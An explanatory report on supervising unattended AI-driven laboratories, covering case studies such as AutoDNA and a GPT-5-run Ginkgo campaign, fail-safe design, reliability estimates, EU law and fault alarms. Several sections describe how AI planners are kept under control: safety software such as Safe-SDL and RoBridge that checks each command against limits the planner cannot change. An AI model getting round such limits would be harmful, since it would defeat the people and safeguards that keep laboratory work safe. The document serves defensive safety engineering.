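# Human supervision of unattended AI-driven laboratories

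## Unattended AI-driven laboratories and the work left to people

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on the results of earlier ones, and automated equipment carries it out. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use them to search through more combinations of ingredients and conditions than a team could try by hand. A search can last from hours to months, and for much of that time nobody needs to be in the room. People come in to refill reagents, clear faults or investigate unusual results.

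Supervising an unattended AI-driven laboratory means deciding when to leave it alone, noticing when something has gone wrong, and stepping in. Few researchers have studied the people who do this. Most of what psychologists and engineers know about supervising automation comes from cockpits, cars, process plants and hospitals, and not all of it applies equally well to laboratories.

In this report, the planner is the software that chooses experiments. It may be an optimisation algorithm or an agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A platform is a set of connected instruments and robots that runs experiments as a unit. An unattended run is a period in which a platform operates with nobody watching it, though someone may be on call. An intervention is anything a person must do for a run to continue, stop safely or restart.

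### One experiment, followed round the loop

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, described AutoDNA, a platform at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. One of its tasks was to find a good recipe for building DNA with an enzyme, one letter at a time. In each cycle, the enzyme adds a letter carrying a chemical block that stops a second letter from following, and another reaction then removes the block. The stepwise yield is the share of strands that gain their letter correctly in a cycle. Small losses multiply over many cycles, so at a yield of 93% only about 56% of eight-letter strands come out complete (0.93 to the eighth power), while at 97.7% about 83% do.

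A user asked for the highest yield in the shortest time, with yield taking priority. The planner found two candidate solutions in the literature for washing the DNA between reactions. The robots tried both, the instruments measured the yields, and the planner kept the better one, which yielded 93.98%, compared with 93.00% for the other. It then added a surfactant (94.20%), raised the concentration of a cobalt salt that helps the enzyme work (96.23%), and increased the amounts of enzyme and nucleotides (98.01%). When it shortened the reaction time, the yield fell to 97.79%, and the planner stopped.

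Every self-driving laboratory repeats this cycle of proposing, executing, measuring and updating. An optimisation algorithm updates by fitting a statistical model to all the results so far. For any untried recipe *x*, the model gives a predicted result μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). One common rule, the upper confidence bound, picks the recipe with the largest value of μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where the constant κ sets how strongly the search favours recipes with uncertain results. After the next measurement, the algorithm refits the model and applies the rule again. AutoDNA's language-model agents do not use such a formula. They read the results as text, propose a cause for a poor yield, such as an inefficient enzyme reaction, and search the literature for something to change.

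In either design, a bad measurement does more damage than it would in a notebook, because the planner uses it to choose the next experiment. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) added random noise to the results of a simulated six-variable experiment. They found that the more noise they added, the worse the optimiser performed and the less certain its model became. They also warn that running more experiments often cannot make up for imprecise ones. Real equipment can produce worse errors than random noise. For example, a half-blocked pipette may err in the same direction every time. If the equipment or its monitoring detects and reports the problem, it is an announced fault. Otherwise it is a silent failure, and the run continues and records wrong data.

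### Degrees of autonomy and operational lifetimes

Volk and Abolhasani sort laboratories by what people still have to do inside the loop.

In a piecewise system, software and equipment have no direct connection, so a scientist transfers the data to the algorithm and the algorithm's next choice back to the bench. In a semi-closed-loop system the two communicate directly, but a person must still do some step, typically taking a measurement on a separate instrument or resetting the equipment before the next batch. A closed-loop system runs the experiments, resets itself, collects and analyses the data and picks the next experiment with no human help. A self-motivated system, the last degree of autonomy, also sets its own scientific goals. Volk and Abolhasani wrote in 2024 that no platform had reached this degree. AutoDNA uses multiple agents but still takes its goal from a user.

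Lower degrees of autonomy have the advantage of routine human checking. Volk and Abolhasani point out that a scientist who transfers every result by hand can discard erroneous conditions and fix equipment problems as they come up. Nobody has to plan these checks, because they happen during the transfer. Closing the loop removes both the manual transfer and the checks, so someone then has to add the checks back deliberately.

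A laboratory's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to how long it can be left unattended, so Volk and Abolhasani propose a separate measure, the operational lifetime, and ask laboratories to report it in four forms. The unassisted lifetime is how long a platform runs before it needs a person, and the assisted lifetime is how long it runs with a person's help. Each has a demonstrated value, which a laboratory has achieved, and a theoretical value, which the equipment could reach if, for example, the chemicals never ran out.

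Their example is their own reactor, which carried out chemical reactions in tiny droplets. One ingredient went bad within two days of being made, so someone had to prepare a fresh supply every two days. Apart from that, the reactor could run for a month without stopping or needing cleaning.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated, droplet reactor | Two days | Up to one month |
| What sets the limit | The ingredient that spoils first | Fouling, wear and the length of the study |

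Both figures are true of the same machine, but a laboratory that advertised only the month would mislead anyone drawing up a staff rota, because the month includes about fourteen visits. Theoretical and demonstrated lifetimes can differ even more. According to Volk and Abolhasani, most studies of small-channel reactors of this type demonstrate lifetimes of hours, though many of the reactors could in theory run more or less indefinitely. They also consider the average lifetime across trials more informative than the best one. A supervisor has the same reason to want the average, and would benefit from knowing the shortest lifetime too.

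### What people did in two recent systems

AutoDNA's longest reported task was to store a sentence in DNA and read it back. The sentence, a 46-byte remark attributed to Stephen Hawking, became 78 short strands. The platform synthesised, stored, prepared and sequenced the strands, then decoded the text correctly. In the 2025 preprint, this took 162.9 hours, or nearly seven days, and used 25 instruments. It involved 9,365 hardware steps, about one a minute, with each call to an instrument function counted as a step. The only manual intervention Wu and colleagues report during the run is refilling reagents. They do not say how often this was needed, so it is unknown how long the platform can run without human help.

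*Nature* published a later version of the work on 4 November 2026. According to 中村 (2026), in the Japanese news article *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* ("How Far Can AI Work in the Laboratory?"), the team now counts 11,382 equipment operations in the storage task and again recovered the data without error. The article lists equipment maintenance as a human chore, in addition to the restocking of reagents and consumables listed in the preprint. The two lists need not conflict, because a count of interventions during one run leaves out the work people did beforehand to make the run possible, and a laboratory manager has to staff both kinds of work.

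The second system connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues set out to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, in which the working contents of broken-open bacteria produce the protein in a small volume of liquid. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much has been made by its fluorescence.

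GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. Each plate had 384 wells and held four copies each of 78 mixtures, along with controls. A validation program rejected any design that broke the rules on volumes, layout or available reagents. Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into machine instructions, and robotic arms and a transport track moved the plates between instruments. The measured protein levels then went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 distinct mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the best earlier result. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) notes that the paper had not gone through peer review.

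Smith and colleagues write that human intervention in the laboratory work consisted mainly of preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables, but their account of the six months describes much more human work. In the first round, copies of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%, and GPT-5's notebook entries drew attention to the problem. Ginkgo staff tested by hand which stock solutions were forming solids and which the dispenser was handling badly. They diluted some stocks, replaced one ingredient with a shorter-chained version, and made another far more alkaline so it would stay dissolved. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

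Later, GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents that the team asked it to rank them and bought the ones that were on sale. After the third round, staff changed the DNA that encodes the protein and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. For the fourth round, they gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools, a newly published rival paper and a more detailed record of each run, including reagent lot numbers and liquid-handling errors. Performance jumped in that round, but because it followed all of these changes, nobody can say how much of the gain came from GPT-5's planning.

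The headline cost of $422 also depends partly on manual work. It comes from tests in small tubes, and Smith and colleagues describe running their tube tests by hand. The same mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the plates.

The automation was still useful within a round, where the robots did work that would have taken a team of technicians a very long time. But the campaign's six months are an assisted lifetime, because people repaired the chemistry between rounds. Staffing plans should not assume that the laboratory ran alone for that long.

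### "Care", or the work that remains

In *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation*, Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025) call this leftover work "care", meaning the tasks that people manage to maintain and support an automated system. Before a run, someone has to translate the aim of an experiment into steps a machine can follow, schedule the instruments and reagents, and check that the steps suit the equipment. For instance, if a device cannot handle 200 microlitres at once, someone has to notice and split the volume into two lots of 100. During and after the run, people set up and clean away, restock supplies, monitor the state of the machines and deal with errors such as a bubble in a pipette.

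AutoDNA and the Ginkgo campaign divided this work between software and people in different ways.

| Task | AutoDNA | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A user, in ordinary language | The research team |
| Designing the experiment | Software agents | GPT-5, within a workflow that staff had built |
| Checking that the design suits the equipment | Software agents, using the reagent inventory and instrument status | A validation program with rules that the team set |
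| Supplying materials | People | People |
| Dealing with poor results | Software agents changed the recipe | GPT-5 changed the recipe; staff changed stock solutions, DNA and bacterial extract |

Software has taken over some of the planning that care requires. When two of AutoDNA's users needed the same heater, its agents rewrote one procedure to use a different instrument that could hold the same temperature. In another test, the agents found that their own code had left out a liquid transfer, an error that would have sent empty wells through the heating and measuring steps. Software has taken over much less of the physical work, and people still carry the bottles in both laboratories.

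Ochiai and colleagues doubt that engineers can automate all the remaining chores one at a time, because there will always be more. A routine that searches the likely spots for a misplaced tube of ethanol may work for one experiment but need rebuilding for the next. They instead propose a laboratory that senses its own state and adapts, a property they call self-maintainability. This is so far a design concept. Even in this design, if a robot drops a plate of samples, the system may prompt the user to choose between abandoning the experiment and continuing with the remaining plates.

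### Bainbridge's argument

The tasks left to people tend to be harder than their number suggests. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", which dealt chiefly with industrial process control. Designers try to remove human operators because they consider them unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left with the least predictable part of the job, which includes watching the automatic system and taking control when it meets a situation the designers did not foresee.

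The second half of Bainbridge's argument is that automation deprives operators of practice. Operators who run a plant by hand learn how it responds and keep that knowledge fresh. When automation takes over the daily handling, their skills get rusty, yet they still have to step in when the plant is behaving abnormally. Bainbridge added that early automated plants could hide the problem because their operators had learned the work in the manual days, but their successors would not have that background. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of diagnosing and controlling a process one has not been actively running. They also described complacency, in which the past reliability of automated equipment leads operators to check it less often than its failure rate warrants.

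da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply Bainbridge to self-driving laboratories in the journal *Digital Discovery*. Their main worry is deskilling, the gradual loss of hands-on expertise as machines take over preparing samples, operating instruments and adjusting conditions. Experienced scientists can draw on years at the bench, though da Silva and colleagues expect them to lose some of that too. Young scientists who start out in automated laboratories may never learn how a pipette feels when something is off, or when an automated result deserves a second look. The article also points to the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley whose 2023 paper, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* also recounts, needed a later correction after outside researchers questioned its claims.

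The article is an opinion piece and includes no measurements of anyone's skills. The surveys it cites asked researchers how they use and regard AI tools in general, so they are weak evidence of whether a technician can still diagnose a faulty dispenser. The Ginkgo campaign supports Bainbridge's first claim, that automation leaves people the tasks designers could not automate, fairly well. Its staff had to find out why solutions were precipitating, a problem that nobody had solved in advance and that called for bench experience. Bainbridge's second claim, that people lose skills they seldom use, is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from other industries. Restocking gives laboratory staff regular contact with the machine, which control-room operators may lack, but loading plates gives them little practice in other tasks.

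In *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) distinguish automation, which makes a process happen without human intervention, from autonomy, which lets the system use feedback to decide how to reach its goal. The software on their own platform, which searches for dye-like molecules, can add or change steps to get round an obstacle. This rescues experiments that a rigid system would discard, but they acknowledge that it makes the platform less transparent, since the finished procedure may differ substantially from the one a scientist designed. Someone who arrives to deal with a fault must first work out what the platform has been doing.

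### Watching, being on call, and visiting

"Supervised" can describe three arrangements. In continuous supervision, a person watches the platform for the whole run and can act at once. In on-call supervision, a person is elsewhere, busy or asleep, and comes when an alert arrives. In periodic supervision, a person visits at set times whether or not anything has happened. The last two leave the run unattended, and many laboratories will need to combine them.

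A person on call learns of a problem only through an alert. Each device on the platform that Canty and colleagues built responds to a command with one of four reports: the operation succeeded, the system was busy, an error occurred that the software can recover from, or an error occurred that requires a person. Only the last is a reason to phone someone, so if a dispenser delivers too little liquid but reports success, the person on call is not alerted.

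A visitor can catch such a failure if they check the samples and data as well as the supply bottles, but it may go unnoticed until the next visit. If a fault is equally likely at any moment and visits come every *T* hours, the average delay is *T*/2 hours. For a reactor visited every two days to supply a fresh ingredient, the delay averages 24 hours and can reach 48. During that time, a closed-loop planner may keep choosing experiments based on bad results.

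The arrangement also determines what a person must do on arrival. Someone called in from home has to reconstruct the run's recent history, which a person who watched the whole run already knows, before the takeover, the transfer of control from the automated system to a person. Since no one can stay on call for a month, a long run also needs shift handovers, in which one person passes responsibility for the run and knowledge of it to the next.

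## Deciding what may run unattended, and for how long

Before choosing between watching, being on call and visiting, a supervisor has to decide whether a run can go unattended. Each run needs its own decision, because a platform that is safe overnight with salt water may be dangerous with a peroxide.

### What happens if something fails

The review starts with the power, cooling, gas, network and robots that a run depends on. The trade magazine Lab Manager advises people to consider everything that could go wrong while an experiment runs unattended. A loss of power or compressed air can stop a stirrer. The water supply can fail, and cooling hoses need clamps or wire to keep them from coming loose.

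Robots introduce hazards that a flask left on a hotplate does not. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, reports that the robots' laser and force sensors cannot detect a spill, a stray vial or a contaminated glove in their path. A robot may also drop a vial and continue working, and its lithium-ion battery can explode if a fire reaches it.

The network matters because the planner may be in another building or country. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that sets up and supervises experiments, including some on equipment it reaches over the internet. In July 2026 the agent lost contact with a chemistry platform, and one experiment never returned a result. The agent recorded that experiment as neither finished nor failed, which kept a guess out of the data, but nobody at the agent's end could see what the robot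 was doing. Equipment therefore has to be able to finish or stop a step without outside instructions.

| What fails | What to find out beforehand | A safe outcome with nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Which devices stop, and which restart when power returns | Heaters stay off until a person resets them, and valves spring to their safe positions |
| Cooling | How hot the mixture gets if cooling never returns | Heating and reagent feeds stop, and the remaining heat cannot push the mixture past its limit |
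| Gas or compressed air | Whether air gets in, pressure builds up or a valve moves | Feeds stop, and excess pressure escapes through a relief device |
| Network | Whether any device waits for a command halfway through a step | A local controller completes or stops the step and starts no more |
| Robot | What it could spill or hit, and what it may be holding when it stops | It stops where it is, and no sample relies on it for removal from the heat |

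A power cut may stop the cooling, stirrer, network and alarm at once, so the review should also cover combinations of these failures.

### A safe state that needs no human action

Lab Manager cites a policy at Dow Chemical that unattended experiments should "fail safe", meaning that they shut down automatically after a failure and do not overheat or build up dangerous pressure. Switching everything off is not enough for some reactions that produce their own heat, because turning off the cooling can start a runaway, in which the heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat.

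A chemist can estimate the worst case by assuming that no heat escapes. Suppose a reaction in water releases 100 kilojoules per mole and the mixture contains one mole of reactant per litre. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the temperature can rise by about 24 °C. A mixture at 50 °C would reach 74 °C, which the equipment can probably tolerate. At four moles per litre, the rise would be about 95 °C, and the mixture would boil. The chemist must also check that no second reaction, such as a decomposition, begins at the higher temperature.

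*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, recommends building this kind of protection into the process. A laboratory can limit the energy available for release, or choose equipment that stays within its material limits even if cooling fails completely. Pressure vessels can have rupture disks and relief valves, which work even if the control system fails. Built-in protection is the only option for processes such as flash Joule heating, which uses a burst of electric current to make materials and can pass 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to respond.

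An experiment should not run unattended if its safety depends on somebody arriving within half an hour. That person's phone may be dead or the road may be closed, and anyone who does arrive would be walking into the hazard.

### Limits the planner cannot change

A planner can write a dangerous command that the equipment accepts. *Safe-SDL* calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and proposes that separate software check every command against limits on temperature, pressure, robot position and chemical compatibility. The planner can issue any command but cannot change these limits.

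For quantities that change continuously, *Safe-SDL* proposes control barrier functions. An engineer defines a quantity *h* that is positive in safe conditions and zero at the limit. For a reactor with a maximum temperature, *h* could be *T*max − *T*. The controller then lets *h* fall no faster than γ*h*, where γ is a constant, so the permitted heating rate is:

d*T*/d*t* ≤ γ(*T*max − *T*)

With a maximum of 80 °C and γ set at 0.1 per minute, the reactor can be heated by at most 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, and by at most 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C. If the planner's command would exceed this limit, the controller substitutes the nearest command that obeys the rule. The guarantee depends on an accurate sensor, a good model of the reactor and enough cooling power to make the correction. The controller cannot cool the reactor during a power cut, so it cannot replace a fail-safe design.

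*Safe-SDL* also proposes simulating each operation before the equipment performs it. In its example, a planner issues a command to inject all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, and the safety software rejects the command. The planner then submits a command to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

The framework presents this as a documented case, but it gives a timeline of events and no reactor measurements. Its first version defers deployment results to later versions. It does cite benchmarks in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. Those results are a good reason not to rely on a model's judgement, but they cannot show that the proposed limits would prevent accidents.

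Other work is at a similar stage. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) adopts the *Safe-SDL* approach, using a simulation to enforce limits on container volume, clearance, shaking speed and chemical compatibility before a run. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) describes a design and a plan for evaluating it. The tests still to do include fault injection, which means deliberately creating faults. The paper also states that no set of limits will cover everything, and calls for safe termination after a complete sensor failure or an unknown reaction. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) is a perspective article that compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars.

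Möller and colleagues provide a working example of limits outside the planner. A program called RoBridge runs on the robot's own computer and checks each request before it reaches the hardware. It rejects a second campaign while one is active, and any quantity outside the platform's declared bounds. The reactor's lamp has five settings, and RoBridge accepts only those. The agent cannot put the platform into or take it out of maintenance, and it cannot start any chemistry until a technician at the bench has certified the vials.

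One early experiment passed these checks but failed at the analysis step. The agent requested a measurement time of 1.64 seconds, which was valid for the intended method, but did not specify the method. The instrument used a default method that did not allow 1.64 seconds. By the time the experiment failed, the monitoring program had queued a second one with the same mistake. Checks on individual values can miss a bad combination, though the only harm here was a wasted experiment.

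The developers tested RoBridge against a simulated platform and in a full dry run, then used it in a real campaign lasting just over five days. The campaign used 0.65 millilitres of reaction mixture at a time, so it provides little evidence about rare accidents or larger volumes. A laboratory can learn more about its own platform by filling it with harmless liquids and cutting the power, the cooling and the network in turn.

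### How long the run may last

Even if every failure is safe, some runs will stop early, and longer runs have more chances to fail. If a run has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. AutoDNA's week-long storage task took just over 9,300 steps, at about one a minute.

| Reliability of each step | Average faults in 9,300 steps | Chance of an uninterrupted run | Time the platform can run with a 95% chance of no fault |
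|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9.3 | 0.01% | Just under an hour |
| 99.99% | 0.93 | 39% | About 9 hours |
| 99.999% | 0.093 | 91% | About 3.7 days |

The last column comes from solving *p*ⁿ = 0.95 for *n* and assuming AutoDNA's pace. On these figures, a device that fails once in 10,000 operations can be left alone overnight but not for a week. A laboratory can estimate its own *p* by dividing the number of faults that needed a person by the number of steps in its logs, then subtracting the result from 1.

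A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. After *N* operations without an incident, one can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 3/*N*. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy after a run of successful operations, typically hundreds. Three hundred operations without an incident would rule out a rate much above 1% at that confidence level, but a system with a rate of 0.5% would still have a 22% chance of completing all 300 without one.

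The formula also assumes that faults are independent, and many are not. A bent gripper may drop one plate after another. Suppose a platform still averages 0.93 faults per run, but they arrive in bursts of five. About 83% of runs would then have no fault, compared with 39% if the faults were independent. Interruptions would be rarer, but each would leave more to repair. Shared causes also weaken backups. If two pumps each fail independently in 1% of runs, both fail in one run in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared power supply, both fail in about one run in 1,000.

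Automatic recovery can greatly reduce how often a platform needs a person. If software clears 90% of faults, a platform with 99.99% reliability per step needs a person no more often than one with 99.999% reliability and no automatic recovery, and its chance of finishing the 9,300 steps without human help rises from 39% to 91%. Recovery works only if the cause of the fault goes away. Repeating a measurement may help after a passing disturbance, but it won't unblock a pipette.

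Reliability, supplies, waste capacity and spoilage each limit how long a run can last, and the shortest of these limits should set the cap. The droplet reactor, for example, used an ingredient that lasted only two days. The supervisor should also consider how many days of data the laboratory could tolerate losing if an undetected failure began just after everyone left. As with the safety limits, the planner should have no control over the software that enforces the cap.

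### Who is on call

Every unattended run needs a named person responsible for it. Lab Manager recommends prominently posting that person's name, address and phone number, any special hazards, and clear directions for shutting down the experiment. The directions are for whoever finds the problem, perhaps a cleaner or a security guard, who may know nothing about the planner.

The person on call needs the authority to stop the run and a way into the building, and should have a deputy. How many platforms one person can cover is a separate staffing question. If the equipment fails safe, the person on call is there to rescue the experiment, and a slow response wastes time and samples but puts nobody in danger.

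### An overnight run that stopped early

One night in the campaign that used RoBridge shows how these decisions work in practice. The platform, RoboChem-Flex, sends small amounts of reagents through a tube under a lamp, then measures the yield by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by their signals in a magnetic field. An optimisation algorithm chose the reaction conditions, while the language-model agent ran and monitored the campaign.

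At 9:38 p.m. Eastern time on 26 July 2026, the operator asked how many experiments would fit before 8:30 the next morning. The agent calculated that 10 hours 50 minutes remained. Recent experiments had taken 40 to 60 minutes, so 10 to 13 would fit if everything went well. The agent recommended a cap of eight new valid measurements to leave room for repeats, and the operator agreed.

The operator had already decided to allow up to three retries for each set of conditions if the NMR analysis failed in certain ways. In earlier experiments, the product's signal had sometimes been too broad to pass the quality check. One such reading gave a yield of 25.0%, but a repeat under the same conditions passed with 48.5%. If the software had accepted the first reading, the algorithm would have treated one of the best sets of conditions as mediocre.

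Three of the previous 14 experiments had failed this check. If each experiment failed independently at that rate, the chance of eight passes in a row would be (11/14)⁸, or about 15%. With up to three retries for each measurement, the chance of reaching eight valid measurements rises to about 98%, and the run needs about ten experiments on average. Ten experiments would take between seven and ten hours, so the cap on retries was reasonable. But it did not guarantee a finish by morning, because eight measurements with three retries each could require 32 experiments, or 21 to 32 hours. The settings that Möller and colleagues list for the run include no finishing time.

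The first experiment gave a yield of 58.8%, the best of the campaign. The second ended with an error message because software had tried to find the smallest value in an empty list. The result contained no yield or NMR peak, so the error did not match any kind of failure the software could retry. The software sent nothing to the optimisation algorithm, paused the campaign and stopped.

Two experiments would have taken until about 11 or 12 at night, and the operator restarted the campaign at about 9:38 the next morning. The stop therefore lost the campaign roughly ten hours of platform time and up to seven measurements. Over the whole campaign, the platform was busy for 34 of 128 hours. Nights and a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation made up most of the remaining time.

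Later results made it clearer what the stop had protected. In the morning the operator told the agent to treat the error as another random NMR failure and try again. The retry gave 54.5%, but the next four measurements were 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%, and the experiment after that failed before analysis. A technician then advised discarding everything from the unexplained error onwards, including all five measurements. The campaign continued with refilled stock solutions, which suggests a problem with the earlier stock but does not establish it.

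If the run had continued overnight, it might have fed the same kind of doubtful data to the algorithm for hours. Some of the lost measurements might have been sound, though. The discarded 54.5% was probably close to the true value, since a later experiment under similar conditions gave 52.3%. Stopping was a defensible choice given the data available at midnight. The software could also have repeated the previous experiment, which had given 58.8%. That would have taken about an hour, and a similar result would have been some evidence that the platform was still working.

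A local contact might have saved more. The robot's computer was set six hours ahead of the operator's time, and Möller and colleagues price its electricity at Dutch rates, so the platform was probably in the Netherlands. The stop would have come between five and six on a Monday morning, local time. Most of the ten idle hours fell within the local working day, when someone at the bench could have inspected the machine while the operator slept.

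### What European law requires

Two EU laws deal directly with the supervision of autonomous systems, and neither sets a maximum length for an unattended experiment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending law has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

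Many laboratory planners will probably fall outside these duties. Choosing experiments is not in itself a listed high-risk use, and Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption is less clear for a planner built on a general-purpose language model, because the model's developer sells it for many other purposes. If a company uses the same planner for research and routine production, the exemption may not cover both uses.

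The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its rules on autonomous mobile machinery could cover a robot that drives between benches, but not an arm bolted to a bench. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that sends a remote supervisor information and warnings of danger. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while this function is inactive. The regulation does not require the supervisor to watch constantly. It excludes machinery specially designed and built for research for temporary use in laboratories, but a standard commercial robot or a permanent installation may not qualify for this exclusion.

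Neither exemption removes an employer's general duty under EU law to assess and reduce risks to workers. For an unattended run, those workers include the person who answers the alarm at night and the first person to enter the lab in the morning.

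## Detecting equipment faults and calling a person

A person on call relies on equipment and software to detect faults. When a fault occurs, a program has to work out whether it can clear the fault itself and, if it can't, get a message to somebody while there is still time to act.

### How equipment reports a fault

Most reports start as device errors, such as when a robot arm hits an unexpected object or the program that drives the arm can no longer communicate with it. *AlabOS* (2024) describes software for running autonomous laboratories. If a programmer planned for an error, the software tries again or asks a person to check the equipment, and the task continues. An error that nobody planned for ends the task, and the software notifies the operators by default. They remove the affected samples, reset the devices and let the other samples proceed.

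Sensors can detect conditions that a device cannot report about itself, such as a warm cooling line or a falling gas pressure. Some alarm limits can stay fixed, but many must change with the recipe, because 70 °C may be correct in one step and a fault in the next. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm hundreds of times. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, a margin by which the reading must fall back before the alarm can sound again. With a limit of 80 °C and a deadband of two degrees, the alarm resets at 78 °C.

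A computer that has crashed or lost power cannot report its own failure, so laboratories also use heartbeats, short signals that a device sends at regular intervals while it is working. A separate monitor raises the alarm when the signals stop. The monitor needs its own power and network connection, or the failure that stops the platform may stop the alarm too.

The monitor should wait for more than one missing heartbeat before raising an alarm. If a device sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1% of them, an alarm after a single missing heartbeat would sound about 14 times a day with nothing wrong. Waiting for three missing heartbeats in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every two years, assuming the losses are independent, and would still detect a real crash within about three minutes. Real networks lose heartbeats in bursts, so the true false alarm rate would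 be higher.

A platform can also keep running without making progress. RoBridge, the program that guards the robot in the overnight run described earlier, estimates the normal length of an experiment from the median of those already completed. By default, it reports an experiment as late only after five times that long. If experiments typically take 50 minutes, more than four hours pass before the report. That is a cautious limit for a platform whose reaction times range from 2 to 90 minutes, and a laboratory with more uniform experiments could use a shorter one.

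Even when equipment reports a fault correctly, the software that receives the report can mishandle it. Möller and colleagues also ran their agent on RAISE, a platform that photographs a droplet and measures the angle at which it meets a surface. The target was 65°. The platform twice reported that a measurement had failed, and the campaign program recorded each failure as 180°, the largest possible angle. The optimiser therefore treated two promising mixtures as very bad ones. The agent later proposed retrying a failed measurement up to twice and then leaving the result blank. An experimentalist traced the failures mainly to a slight shift in the light behind the droplet, which retrying does not fix.

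### What cameras add

Cameras can detect events that no instrument has a sensor for. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera system for a self-driving laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The system looks for missing lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and hot spots. It does not look for dropped vials or jammed grippers, so it can complement equipment monitoring but not replace it.

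Some of the system's stations combine a colour and depth camera with loudspeakers, and others have a heat camera. Object-detection software finds people in the images. A vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, then checks what they are wearing and whether they are upright. If someone has no lab coat, the system stops the mobile robots and plays spoken reminders. After ten minutes it messages staff through Slack, a workplace chat service. For a possible collapse or a hot spot, it also uses the model to choose where to send the robots so they stay out of the way. The system sends the message about a hot spot after it has sent the robots off. A laboratory would do better to send the message first, since it does not depend on where the robots are.

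Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested two models on recordings from the laboratory, varying the wording of the questions and the information that came with them.

| Test | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person wearing a lab coat? | 67.5% correct | 97.5% correct |
| Is the person upright? | 50% correct | 97% correct |
| Safe robot positions after a collapse | 2 of 10 trials | 10 of 10 trials |
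| Safe robot positions near a fire | 1 of 10 trials | 10 of 10 trials |

In a further test, once the system had detected a missing coat, it stopped the robots and sent the message every time.

The paper's main figures are 97% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where to send the robots. However, both perfect scores for robot positions came when ordinary software had already removed the unsafe positions from the list. Even with this filtering, one of the models succeeded in only three and five trials out of ten after a collapse. Without it, the models sometimes sent robots towards the fire.

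The detection figures are hard to use because they combine missed hazards with false alarms, and a supervisor needs the two separately. If the system wrongly flagged 3% of pictures of upright people and checked one such picture a minute, it would raise about 14 false alarms in an eight-hour day. If nearly all its errors were misses, it would rarely raise a false alarm but could overlook a person on the floor. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system. They consider these models more promising for alerting people than for making safety decisions.

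In the tests, the heat camera's alarm threshold was 55 °C, so any reaction meant to run hotter than that within its view would trigger an alarm unless staff raised the limit.

### When RoBridge restarts and when it needs a person

The platform's control software recovers from the device errors it recognises, so only unrecognised faults reach RoBridge. Möller and colleagues assume that most of these are temporary, such as a device briefly losing its connection. RoBridge therefore reconnects to the platform and restarts the campaign, unless the fault is of a kind that would recur in the same way.

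| What happens | What RoBridge does | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| A device disconnects or a sensor times out | Restarts the campaign | No |
| A configuration error, an impossible recipe or a programming fault | Does not restart | Yes |
| The same fault occurs twice in a row | Stops restarting, whatever the type of fault | Yes |
| The platform asks for help with its samples | Pauses the campaign, then resumes it after a technician has corrected the vial layout | Yes |
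| A check cannot establish whether the experiment is still running | Reports "unknown" and leaves the campaign alone | Not yet |
| RoBridge itself crashes during a campaign | Goes into an error state when it starts up again | Yes |

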